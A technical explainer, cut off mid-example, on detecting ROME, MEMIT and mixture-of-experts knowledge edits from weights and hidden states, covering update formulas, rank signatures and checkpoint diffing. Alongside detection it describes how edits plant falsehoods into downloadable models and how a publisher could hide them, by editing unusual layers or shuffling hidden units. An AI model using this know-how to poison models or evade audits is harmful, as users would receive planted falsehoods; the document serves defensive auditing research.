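# Detecting ROME, MEMIT and related knowledge edits from model weights and hidden states

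## What a knowledge edit changes and what an examiner can see

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing a trained language model's answers about chosen facts without retraining it. Retraining is expensive and facts go out of date, so a developer may want to correct one answer and leave everything else alone. The same methods can insert a falsehood just as easily. Two of the best-known editors, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), compute a matrix and add it to one or a few of the model's weight matrices. Researchers call this family of methods locate-then-edit, because they first pick the layers that seem to hold a fact and then solve for a change to the weights there. The result is an ordinary checkpoint (a saved file of weights) with the same size and shape as the base model.

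Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*. They made a single change to one matrix of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then tested it with prompts quite unlike the statement they had inserted. Prompted about travelling from Berlin to the tower, the edited model described a train journey to Rome. Prompted about what stands across from the tower, it continued with the Vatican. They also tested the method on 2,000 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After editing, GPT-J preferred the false answer to the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt.

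Someone who downloads this model is unlikely to notice the edit by chatting with it. On questions about neighbouring subjects (where is the Louvre?), the edited GPT-J still preferred the right answer 78.9% of the time, against 83.0% before editing. The edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same fact stated the other way round, so a question that starts from the city can miss an edit to the tower. The downloader also doesn't know to ask about the tower. Anyone can put a model on the Hugging Face hub, a public repository, with one line of Python and no validation. That risk helped motivate *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), the first work to pose the detection of knowledge edits as a task. Instead of guessing questions, an examiner can look at the weights and at what happens inside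 the model as it runs.

### The part of the network that an edit changes

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, the hidden state, for each token position. Each layer adds its output to that vector, so the vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers affect one another only through this stream, so an edit at layer 5 reaches layer 20 as a vector added to it.

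Two kinds of block write to the stream. Attention copies information from one token position to another. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on each position by itself, in two steps. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, it computes

m = W · σ(W_in · h)

where h is the hidden state, W_in is a matrix that expands it, σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and W is the matrix that brings the result back to the width of the stream. W, the MLP output matrix, is the one that ROME and MEMIT change. The inner width is typically four times the width of the stream. In GPT-J the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the inner vector 16,384, so each W has about 67 million entries, roughly 1% of the model.

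The reason for editing this matrix goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, but their role was poorly understood. Geva and colleagues proposed that each row of the first matrix acts as a key that detects a pattern in the text, and that each key is paired with a value in the second matrix, which the block adds to its output in proportion to the key's activation. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows or phrases ending in a time range.

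Meng and colleagues keep the idea of a key-value memory but apply it to whole vectors instead of single neurons. They treat the whole vector of inner activations that enters W as the key k, and the whole vector that comes out as the value v, so that Wk = v. The rest of the literature on these editors follows this reading. (The word "key" thus has two meanings in this field. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses it for the activations, but keeps one value vector per neuron.) For a fact about the Eiffel Tower, the key that matters is the one at the last token of the subject, "Tower". Their evidence for this position is an experiment in which they corrupted the subject's embeddings, so that the model lost the answer, and then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring states at the last subject token brought the answer back,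 and in the middle layers this depended heavily on the MLP blocks.

An edit adds a matrix to W so that a chosen key returns a new value. Suppose the key k represents the Eiffel Tower and the new value makes the model answer "Rome". The residual r is the new value minus the old one, and the simplest matrix that makes the change is rkᵀ/‖k‖². After the edit, k returns the new value, and any key orthogonal to k returns exactly what it did before. ROME adjusts the row kᵀ so that the edit disturbs other keys less.

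It is more doubtful whether W is really where the model stores its facts, but an examiner can mostly leave that question open. The traces in the weights come from how the editor computes its update, so they would be there even if the view of W as a memory turned out to be wrong.

### Rank, singular values and norm

Three notions from linear algebra recur in nearly every detection method, and a matrix with four entries is enough to show them:

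```
| 2  1 |     | 1.5  1.5 |     |  0.5  -0.5 |
| 1  2 |  =  | 1.5  1.5 |  +  | -0.5   0.5 |
```

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. The matrix on the left has rank two because neither row is a multiple of the other. In each matrix on the right, the second row is a multiple of the first, so each has rank one and equals a single column vector times a single row vector. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one parts at right angles to one another and orders them by size. These sizes are called singular values, and here they are 3 and 1. The Frobenius norm measures the size of the whole matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here it is √10, about 3.16, which is also the square root of 3² + 1².

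Now let the matrix on the left stand for W, and let an edit add the column (1, 2) times the row (3, −3):

```
| 2  1 |     | 3  -3 |     | 5  -2 |
| 1  2 |  +  | 6  -6 |  =  | 7  -4 |
```

An examiner who has W before and after the edit can subtract one from the other and get the middle matrix back exactly. Its second row is twice its first, so its rank is one, and the examiner can read off both the row and the column, up to scale. An examiner who has only the matrix on the right can learn less. Its rank is two, as it was before the edit, so the rank doesn't reveal the edit. Its singular values are about 9.7 and 0.6, far more lopsided than 3 and 1, which might look suspicious to someone who knew what to expect. The larger of its two SVD components has rows of roughly (4.8, −2.5) and (7.2, −3.7). This is recognisably similar to the true update but distorted, because the SVD can't separate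 what came from training from what came from the edit.

In a real model, how closely an update resembles the largest component of the edited matrix depends on the update's size relative to the original weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the two for ROME and found a close match in GPT2-XL but a weak one in Llama 3.

### In what sense the change is sparse

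These editors are surgical or localised in the sense that they change few matrices. ROME changes one, and MEMIT spreads its update over a short run of neighbouring layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses layers 3 to 8 for GPT-J. Every other tensor stays bit-for-bit identical to the base model, unless someone has changed the model in other ways.

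The change inside an edited matrix is usually dense. The entry in row i and column j of a rank-one update is the i-th number of the column vector times the j-th number of the row vector, so it is zero only when one of those numbers is zero. A ROME edit to GPT-J can therefore alter practically all 67 million entries of W, most of them very slightly, so searching for a handful of suspicious weights is the wrong approach. Some earlier editors did alter small sets of neurons, and Meng and colleagues contrast MEMIT with them. A column vector of 4,096 numbers and a row vector of 16,384 still describe the whole ROME update.

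*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an editor inserts N facts in one batch, the weight difference generally has rank N. When N is 1 or 50, an examiner can therefore count the edits by computing the rank. But MEMIT can insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, and the rank can't count that many edits because a matrix with 4,096 rows has a rank of at most 4,096.

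*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports another finding that resembles sparsity. The paper looks for a small set of weights in the edited matrix that, when set to zero, would break an edit. A single mask was trained on 3,000 edits and then applied to unseen edits from the same ten relations. Depending on the model and the editor, it zeroed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the matrix, and the original answer became more probable than the edited one in 68% to 82% of the unseen cases. By a stricter test, the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model in 60% to 78% of cases.

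The mask deletes both the trained weight and the edit's contribution at each position, so it shows where the edit's effect is easy to disrupt, which doesn't mean the edit is confined to those few per cent of the weights. More importantly, if deleting some weights brings "Paris" back, then "Paris" was still somewhere in the network. Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original answer rather than overwrite it, using an exaggerated signal that attention in later layers picks up. It may therefore be possible to repair a checkpoint without the base model.

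### Three levels of access

What an examiner can do depends first on what they hold.

An examiner is best placed with the weights of both the suspect checkpoint and its base model, because subtracting one from the other gives the weight difference ΔW for every matrix. This is the main setting of Sun and colleagues, whose attacker compares a model before and after editing to learn which private information a company has removed. The mathematics is the same for an auditor, but their attacker also knows which editing algorithm the company used and has a list of candidate subjects and relations that includes the true ones. In practice, an examiner must also have the right base model. If the publisher fine-tuned the model as well as editing it, ΔW contains both changes and is no longer cleanly low-rank.

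Often the examiner has only the suspect checkpoint, since the publisher may not have named or released the base model. Youssef and colleagues define this case strictly, so that the examiner has the edited weights but knows neither the original matrix nor any part of the edited fact. The examiner can still run the model on any text and read its hidden states. This case is less distinct from the first level than the definition suggests, because one of their methods learns to read the edited object out of a matrix by training on 600 edited matrices, which somebody has to produce by editing a copy of the model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* explicitly addresses the same difficulty by letting the examiner practise on a related model, such as another one tuned from the same foundation model.

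At the third level, the examiner can send prompts through an interface and see next-token probabilities, but not weights or hidden states. Here too, a base model may or may not be available for comparison. The "gray-box" attacker of Sun and colleagues sees outputs from before and after the edit, while a classifier in *Has this Fact been Edited?* uses only the suspect model's 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. If an interface returns only text, repeated sampling can in theory approximate the probabilities.

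### Four tasks

"Detecting an edit" can mean several things, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for another.

The most basic task is to decide whether anyone has edited the model at all, which is different from deciding whether a particular fact was edited. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) uses the term "editedness detection" for both, applying it to an output or a whole model. But the classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* are for models already known to contain edits, and they sort a supplied list of facts into edited and unedited. An examiner with no particular fact in mind therefore cannot use them.

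The examiner's next task is to find the edited matrix. If the base model is available, the examiner can compare the two models' files. Otherwise, the examiner needs a statistic that distinguishes an edited layer from its neighbours, and one that works in one family of models may fail in another. Locating the matrix doesn't reveal the content of the edit, but it tells the examiner where to apply more compute-intensive methods.

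Recovering the fact means finding its subject, relation and object, and existing methods tend to recover different parts. Sun and colleagues recover the subject and the wording of the prompt from ΔW, then query the base model for the original answer. Youssef and colleagues target the edited object, reasoning that this is the output an attacker wants from the model. Knowing that the planted answer is "Rome" narrows the search a good deal, but the examiner still has to find the subject it was planted for.

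The last task is to undo the edit. An examiner who has the base model can copy the original matrix back. Without the base model, the examiner can use a method from Youssef and colleagues that drops the largest components of the edited matrix's SVD and keeps the rest, which requires no knowledge of the edited fact. Removing the new answer doesn't always restore the old one. With the setting that restored the most answers in GPT-J, the original answer came back in 80% of cases and the edited answer survived in about 2%. In nearly a fifth, the model predicted something else. The method also can't target individual edits, so if a checkpoint contains a hundred honest corrections and one planted falsehood, it removes the corrections too. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* presents a method that reverses only the edits the examiner picks.

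## How ROME and MEMIT compute their weight updates

To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, ROME needs a layer to edit, a key that represents the tower, a value that makes the model answer "Rome", and a matrix that maps the key to that value while changing little else. The layer comes from an experiment run once per model, and the key and value come from running the model on a few short texts. The matrix comes from a formula, which determines most of what an examiner can later find in the weights.

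### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose the layer using causal tracing, the same experiment that pointed them to the last subject token. Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the subject's embeddings. The third run uses the same noise, but the experimenter restores one saved hidden state and lets the model compute the rest from there. The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

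"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" averaged its causal tracing results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) knew. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% with noise added to the subject's embeddings. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the MLP outputs, over ten neighbouring layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6 points.

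Meng and colleagues showed the dependence on the MLP blocks most clearly by restoring single states again while freezing the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers still did, which points to the MLPs in between. Freezing attention did not have this result.

Based on this evidence, ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, roughly the centre of the MLP effect, and layer 5 of GPT-J. It takes its key from the last token of the subject, although the averages hide cases where the decisive states were at an earlier token. These states were at "Mitsubishi" for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters and at "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player.

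### The key and the target value

The key at the subject's last token depends somewhat on the words before the subject, so ROME has the model generate short random prefixes, places each one before the subject, and averages the resulting keys. The published settings use twenty prefixes, ten with five tokens each and ten with ten tokens each. Without the prefixes, the overall editing score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

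Words after the subject can't influence the key, because a GPT-style model processes text from left to right. The key therefore represents the tower, whichever fact about it the editor wants to change. Edits to the tower's location and to its architect would use practically the same key.

The target value has to carry the rest, meaning the relation and the new object. ROME finds it by gradient descent on a single vector z, with all the model's weights fixed. At each step it overwrites the MLP output at the subject's last token with z, checks how likely the model now is to continue the prompt with "Rome", and adjusts z to raise that probability. The loss, averaged over the prefixes, is

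L(z) = −log P_z("Rome" | prompt) + KL(P_z ‖ P)

where P_z is the model with z in place and P is the original model. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. ROME computes it on the prompt "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower. This doesn't always work. After an edit that credited the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. The search takes at most twenty steps, and the whole edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

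The resulting vector is whatever output at this layer leads the later layers to produce "Rome", so its meaning depends on the rest of the network. It is not a word vector for "Rome". Because the prefixes are random, two people who insert the same fact into the same model will normally get slightly different matrices.

### Solving for the update

ROME now needs a ΔW such that (W + ΔW)k equals the target value v. Infinitely many matrices satisfy this, and ROME takes the one that least disturbs the keys the layer already handles. Let K₀ hold those existing keys as columns and V₀ their values, and suppose that training has made W the least-squares fit between them. Then W satisfies the normal equation

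W K₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ

The edited matrix should minimise the same squared error, subject to the constraint (W + ΔW)k = v. Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ and setting the derivative to zero gives

(W + ΔW) K₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V₀ and leaves ΔW K₀K₀ᵀ = Λkᵀ. The matrix K₀K₀ᵀ is the key covariance C up to a constant, which Λ can absorb, so ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint fixes Λ. Since ΔW times k must equal the residual r = v − Wk, Λ has to be r / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and therefore

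ΔW = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Nobody can list the keys and values that a model learned in training, but the formula needs only C. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, taken at every token as the model processed Wikipedia articles. The assumption that W is a least-squares optimum is doubtful for a network that gradient descent trained to predict text, but the formula doesn't depend on it. Minimizing the average squared change in the layer's output on ordinary text, subject to ΔW k = r, gives the same formula.

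ROME's update is a column vector, r, times a row vector, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, divided by a scalar. The row encodes the subject, and the column encodes the relation and the new object, but only as a difference, because r is the new value minus the value W returned for the subject before the edit.

For a small example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, C = diag(4, 1), k = (1, 1), and the target value (3, 0). With this C, ordinary keys have four times as much average squared size along the first axis as along the second. W currently returns (1, 1) for this key, so r = (2, −1). Next, C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25, which makes the row (0.2, 0.8):

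```
ΔW  =  |  2 |  x  | 0.2  0.8 |  =  |  0.4   1.6 |
       | -1 |                      | -0.2  -0.8 |
```

The edited matrix has rows (1.4, 1.6) and (−0.2, 0.2), and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (3, 0), as intended.

The simpler update rkᵀ/‖k‖², with rows (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), would also hit the target, but it would change the layer's output on ordinary keys by an average squared size of 6.25, compared with 4 for ROME. ROME does better by putting most of its weight on the second axis, where ordinary keys are small. Its matrix is larger, though, with a Frobenius norm of 1.84 compared with 1.58. The formula keeps an edit's side effects small but not necessarily its matrix, which matters when detecting edits by their norm.

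To recover the direction of the key k, an examiner has to multiply the row (0.2, 0.8) by C, which gives (0.8, 0.8).

### A mistake in the original code

For some facts, a single ROME edit wrecked the whole model, which then repeated one word endlessly and failed at unrelated tasks. Researchers called these disabling edits and noticed that their update matrices were unusually large. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for a cause in the mathematics and found none. The trouble was in the code, which mixed two versions of the key. Writing k for the average over prefixes and k° for the key of the bare prompt, the code computed

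ΔW = (v − Wk°) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

The denominator of the correct formula, kᵀC⁻¹k, is always positive. The mixed version's denominator isn't guaranteed to be positive, and it can come close to zero when the two keys differ a lot. In the example above, suppose the bare key is (1, −0.2) while the average stays (1, 1). The denominator drops from 1.25 to 0.05, and the update becomes a matrix with rows (10, 40) and (1, 4), more than twenty times the size of the correct one. The edited matrix still returns exactly (3, 0) for the bare key, so the edit passes the most obvious test, which may be part of why the error persisted for so long.

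The repaired version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. Its updates were orders of magnitude smaller in the cases where the original code failed. For 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the repair made only a modest difference (an overall score of 92.2 against 89.3). When Gupta and colleagues made the same 5,000 edits one after another in a single model, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.9% of cases with r-ROME and in 62.4% with the original code.

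Consistent keys prevent the collapse, but the edit can still fail. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested the same fix, called C-ROME, on the facts that had caused collapse. The edited models didn't collapse, but they mostly failed to produce the new answer, because a user's prompt without a prefix yields a key far from the averaged one. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised the success rate to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Reworded prompts still worked only 17% and 33% of the time, respectively.

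The buggy update still has rank one and its row is still C⁻¹k, so detection methods that rely on either property should work on it too. But its size can differ greatly from that of a correct update, so a detector tuned on the original code may work partly because of the bug.

### MEMIT: many facts at once

ROME's constraint covers one fact. MEMIT inserts N facts together and treats them the way it treats the old ones, as pairs to fit with as little squared error as possible. Let K now hold the N new keys as columns and V the N new values. MEMIT minimises

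‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖(W + ΔW)K − V‖²

The normal equation for this sum is (W + ΔW)(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ. Subtracting W K₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ as before, and moving WKKᵀ to the right-hand side, gives ΔW(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = (V − WK)Kᵀ. The bracket V − WK is the matrix R, whose columns are the residuals of the N facts. So

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here C is K₀K₀ᵀ, which MEMIT estimates as the average of kkᵀ over Wikipedia text multiplied by a number λ. The scale of C cancels out in ROME, but in MEMIT it sets how heavily the old associations are weighted relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues use λ = 15,000 for GPT-J. Raising λ protected neighbouring facts better but made the edits weaker, and the overall score was highest at around λ = 10,000.

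With one fact, the formula reduces to r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k). This is ROME's update with a 1 added to the denominator, so it has the same direction but is shorter. In the small example (with λ = 1), the edit moves W's output 56% of the way to the target, to about (2.11, 0.44) instead of (3, 0). Meng and colleagues found that for small numbers of facts, ROME's edits worked better than MEMIT's on reworded prompts, which they attributed to ROME's hard constraint. Beyond about thirty facts, ROME, which has to insert them one by one, performed worse than MEMIT.

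The reason why a batch of N facts normally gives an update of rank N is easiest to see after some rearranging:

ΔW = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

Every column of ΔW is a linear combination of the N columns of R, so the rank of ΔW can't exceed N. It equals N whenever the N residuals are linearly independent and the N keys are too, which is normal for a modest batch in a space with thousands of dimensions. An exception is a batch with two facts about the same subject. MEMIT's keys depend only on the subject, so the two facts share a key and add one direction instead of two, and counting edits by rank gives too low a total.

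In a MEMIT update, each row of ΔW is a linear combination of the vectors C⁻¹k for all the edited subjects, and each column is a linear combination of all the residuals. An examiner can recover the space that the subjects' vectors span, but can't read each vector directly from the matrix, as is possible for the single subject of a ROME update.

EMMET, an editor from *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), closes the gap between the two methods. The paper describes both as a trade-off between preserving old associations and memorising new ones. ROME enforces the new ones exactly, and MEMIT fits them by least squares. EMMET enforces a whole batch exactly. Repeating the Lagrangian derivation with N constraints instead of one gives

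ΔW = R (KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

which is MEMIT's formula without the I, and which turns back into ROME's when N is 1. The columns and rows span the same spaces as before, so the choice between MEMIT and EMMET should matter little to a method that looks only at those spaces. EMMET does need independent keys, since the inner matrix has no inverse otherwise.

### How MEMIT spreads the change over layers

MEMIT divides each edit among several layers on the grounds that small changes to many layers do less damage than a large change to one. Meng and colleagues chose layers 6 to 10 for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. Common configurations for Llama-3-8B use layers 4 to 8.

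The method first looks for a target at the last layer of the range, L. This time it searches for a whole hidden state z instead of an MLP output, because by layer L the stream should contain the new fact in full, whichever layers supplied it. In GPT-J, the code limits the difference between z and the original state h to three-quarters of the length of h. It then edits the layers in ascending order. At layer l the residual for each fact is

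r = (z − h) / (L − l + 1)

In GPT-J, layer 3 therefore gets a sixth of the gap. MEMIT then runs the edited model again to collect fresh keys and measure the remaining gap. Layer 4 gets a fifth of that remainder, layer 5 gets a quarter of what is left after that, and so on until layer 8 gets all that is left. If every layer closed exactly its share, each would contribute a sixth of the original gap. But least-squares fitting tends to fall short, and the shortfall is carried forward to the last layer.

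Each layer has its own keys and its own C, so the rows of the updates differ from layer to layer. The columns should be more alike, since all the updates are meant to close the same gap in the residual stream. Comparing a MEMIT-edited model with its base should therefore show low-rank changes with related columns in adjacent layers, whereas ROME leaves a single rank-one change.

### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

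An examiner who knows how editors choose layers knows where to look first. Some choose by causal tracing, but the locations picked out by such interventions on activations are not necessarily the ones where edits perform best. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) attributes this finding to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023). The usual argument for choosing by causal tracing is that edits at the traced layers work. Hase and colleagues objected that a successful edit shows only that one can change the answer from that layer. It doesn't show that edits succeed in proportion to the tracing effect, or that no other layer would do as well or better.

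Experiments by Meng and colleagues support using causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They ran ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL, and edits generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. In the MEMIT paper, they tried five sets of layers in GPT-J, and edits to late MLPs with a low tracing effect performed considerably worse.

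But the ROME paper's fine-tuning baselines suggest that the best layer to edit depends at least partly on the editing method. Fine-tuning one MLP layer at a time worked best at layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, both well outside the traced region. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, there is no reason to expect the layer where a trace peaks to be special. Most plausibly, tracing finds a region where ROME-style edits work but is a poor guide to the best layer within that region, or to the best layer for a different kind of editor.

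Researchers have largely ignored the dispute in practice. *Moir* (2026) traced Llama-3.1-8B, found recall concentrated in layers 2 to 8 with a peak at layer 4, and edited the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B by tracing, although it also compared eight candidate ranges on 1,000 CounterFact edits. The early and middle MLP layers are thus a sensible place for an examiner to start. However, editing those layers is a convention, and the update formula works on any linear map. The Mamba paper applied it to several projection matrices in an architecture that isn't a transformer. Somebody who wants to hide an edit can put it in an unusual place, probably with some loss of quality.

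### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, have no single MLP output matrix per layer. They use a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each layer holds a pool of small MLPs, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for any one token. The layer's output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts,

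m = Σ gⱼ Wⱼ kⱼ

where gⱼ is the router's weight for expert j, kⱼ is that expert's own key, and Wⱼ is its down-projection, the counterpart of W. (Experts, like the MLPs of most recent dense models, have two input matrices whose outputs they multiply to form the key. This doesn't change the role of the down-projection.)

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced which parts of several mixture-of-experts (MoE) models contribute to factual answers, and found that early layers screen experts before later layers amplify the result. The first editor built for MoE weights was *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, February 2026). It changes the down-projections of the experts that the edited prompts activate, in layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and leaves the router's weights unchanged.

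The experts' contributions add up, so the right change to one depends on the changes to the others. Solving for all of them at once would mean inverting a matrix 128 times as wide as in a dense layer. MoEEdit instead solves for one expert at a time while holding the rest fixed, and cycles through them all several times. It also projects each update so that it has no effect on a sample of keys the editor wants to protect. After 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of fifty, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 99.3% of cases for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 95.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. On reworded prompts, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was only 44.1%.

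By these formulas, a single fact should leave a rank-one change in up to eight down-projections in each of the five layers, or up to forty small matrices. In a larger batch, the rank of the change in each expert is at most the number of edited facts routed to it. An examiner with the base model could therefore learn how the router distributed the edited subjects, information that isn't available from a dense model.

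Edits to experts may also leave a trace in the activations, because changing one layer alters the input to the routers in later layers. Gu and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of experts chosen before and after editing, as a share of all the experts in either set. After ordinary fine-tuning of layer 7, the overlap in layers 11 to 40 fell to between 24% and 31%, and it was about as low on facts they hadn't edited. MoEEdit kept the overlap at 87% to 90%, or about 73% without the projection. Its edits are therefore harder to detect from changes in routing than ordinary fine-tuning is.

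In May 2026, Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues returned to a closed formula in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*. They first tried a more direct adaptation of MEMIT, which treats the experts as unrelated blocks. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reached 94.8% on the edited prompts but only 69.7% on reworded ones. They attribute this gap to the adaptation ignoring the similarities that experts in a layer develop by training together. Their editor, MoTE, stacks the down-projections into a three-dimensional array, extracts the main directions along which the experts vary, and solves for a small core of numbers that combines those directions.

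This raised the score on reworded prompts to 82.6%, still below the 86.5% that Maksimov and colleagues measured for MoEEdit, but editing 1,000 facts took 77 seconds instead of MoEEdit's 477. In GPT-OSS-20B, MoTE had almost no benefit over the direct adaptation, doing better on the edited prompts but slightly worse on reworded ones.

MoTE changes weights in a different pattern from MoEEdit. Its update formula assigns a change to every expert in an edited layer, including experts that the edited prompts are never routed to, and all these changes are built from one shared set of output directions. MoTE solves for the update only at the last edited layer and reuses the same core in the earlier ones, divided by two, three and so on. Both editors change only down-projections. Some checkpoints, including Qwen3's, store all of a layer's down-projections in a single tensor, so an examiner has to separate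 the experts before computing any ranks.

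## Recognising an edit by comparing a checkpoint with its base model

An examiner who holds the base model can often recognise a ROME or MEMIT edit with little more than a subtraction:

1. Check that the suspect checkpoint really descends from the chosen base model.
2. Subtract each base matrix from its counterpart in the suspect, and list the matrices that differ.
3. Take the SVD of each difference ΔW.
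4. Count the singular values that are too large to be noise.

The list of changed matrices shows how widely the change spreads through the model, and the rank of the change in each matrix is its number of independent directions. Together, these are usually enough to distinguish an edit from ordinary training.

An investigator can easily pick the wrong base model. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared thirteen released models with their predecessors, first measuring the cosine similarity between their weights. It was at least 0.99 for ordinary instruction-tuned models, and 0.20 to 0.60 for code and maths models with much more additional training. For the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B and the main release of its supposed base, it was 0.00. A mid-training checkpoint on a separate branch of the repository matched at 0.995. The singular values of the difference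 between the two unrelated models would not have revealed the mistake on their own, because they looked much like those of a real fine-tuning update.

A publisher can also deliberately spoil the subtraction. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that a publisher can shuffle an MLP's hidden units and rearrange the matrices on either side to match. The model then behaves exactly as before, but ΔW becomes large in every direction. The shuffle should be simple to undo if the edit was made with ROME or MEMIT. These methods don't change the MLP's input matrix, so an examiner can match its rows between the two files and put the units back in order before subtracting.

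### What different changes look like

| Change | Matrices that differ | Singular values above the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One ROME edit | One MLP output matrix | One |
| A MEMIT batch of N facts | MLP output matrices in a few adjacent layers | About N in each, up to the size of the matrix |
| A merged LoRA adapter | Many, often in every layer | The same small number in each, such as 8 or 16 |
| Full fine-tuning | Nearly all | Usually most of them |

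For the editors, the table follows from the update formulas. The usual locations are also predictable. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, list layer 17 of GPT2-XL for ROME and layers 13 to 17 for MEMIT. (Meng and colleagues call the ROME layer 18, presumably because they count from one.)

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix. Merging the adapter adds the product of these two matrices, which has a fixed maximum rank, to the base weights. In the experiments in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA left the embedding and output layers bit-for-bit identical to the base model's, while full fine-tuning changed both, so these layers are worth checking early.

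Full fine-tuning changes weight matrices in many directions. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compared two released instruction-tuned models with their bases and found that every MLP difference had full rank. The directions differ greatly in strength, however. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the strongest direction held an average of 4.2% of an update's squared Frobenius norm, compared with 0.6% in a random matrix. A ROME update has rank one, so a single direction holds the entire squared norm.

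Some changes fall between these types. A MEMIT batch of 10,000 facts can make full-rank changes to GPT-J's matrices, so it can be told apart from full fine-tuning only because it is confined to a few layers. A rank-one LoRA adapter trained on a single MLP output matrix would look just like a ROME edit until the examiner tested whether its row vector corresponds to a real subject.

### What 16-bit storage does to the difference

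Most released checkpoints store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits. Near a weight w, adjacent bf16 values are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 apart. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) shows that rounding therefore erases every change smaller than |w|/512, and some changes of up to |w|/256. After a larger change, the weight is rounded to the nearest bf16 value.

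This destroys the exact low rank of an edit. Take the small ROME update from the previous section, which turned the identity matrix into one with rows (1.4, 1.6) and (−0.2, 0.2), and suppose that the file can hold only multiples of 0.5. The examiner who subtracts the two files gets the matrix on the right instead of the one on the left:

```
|  0.4   1.6 |         | 0.5   1.5 |
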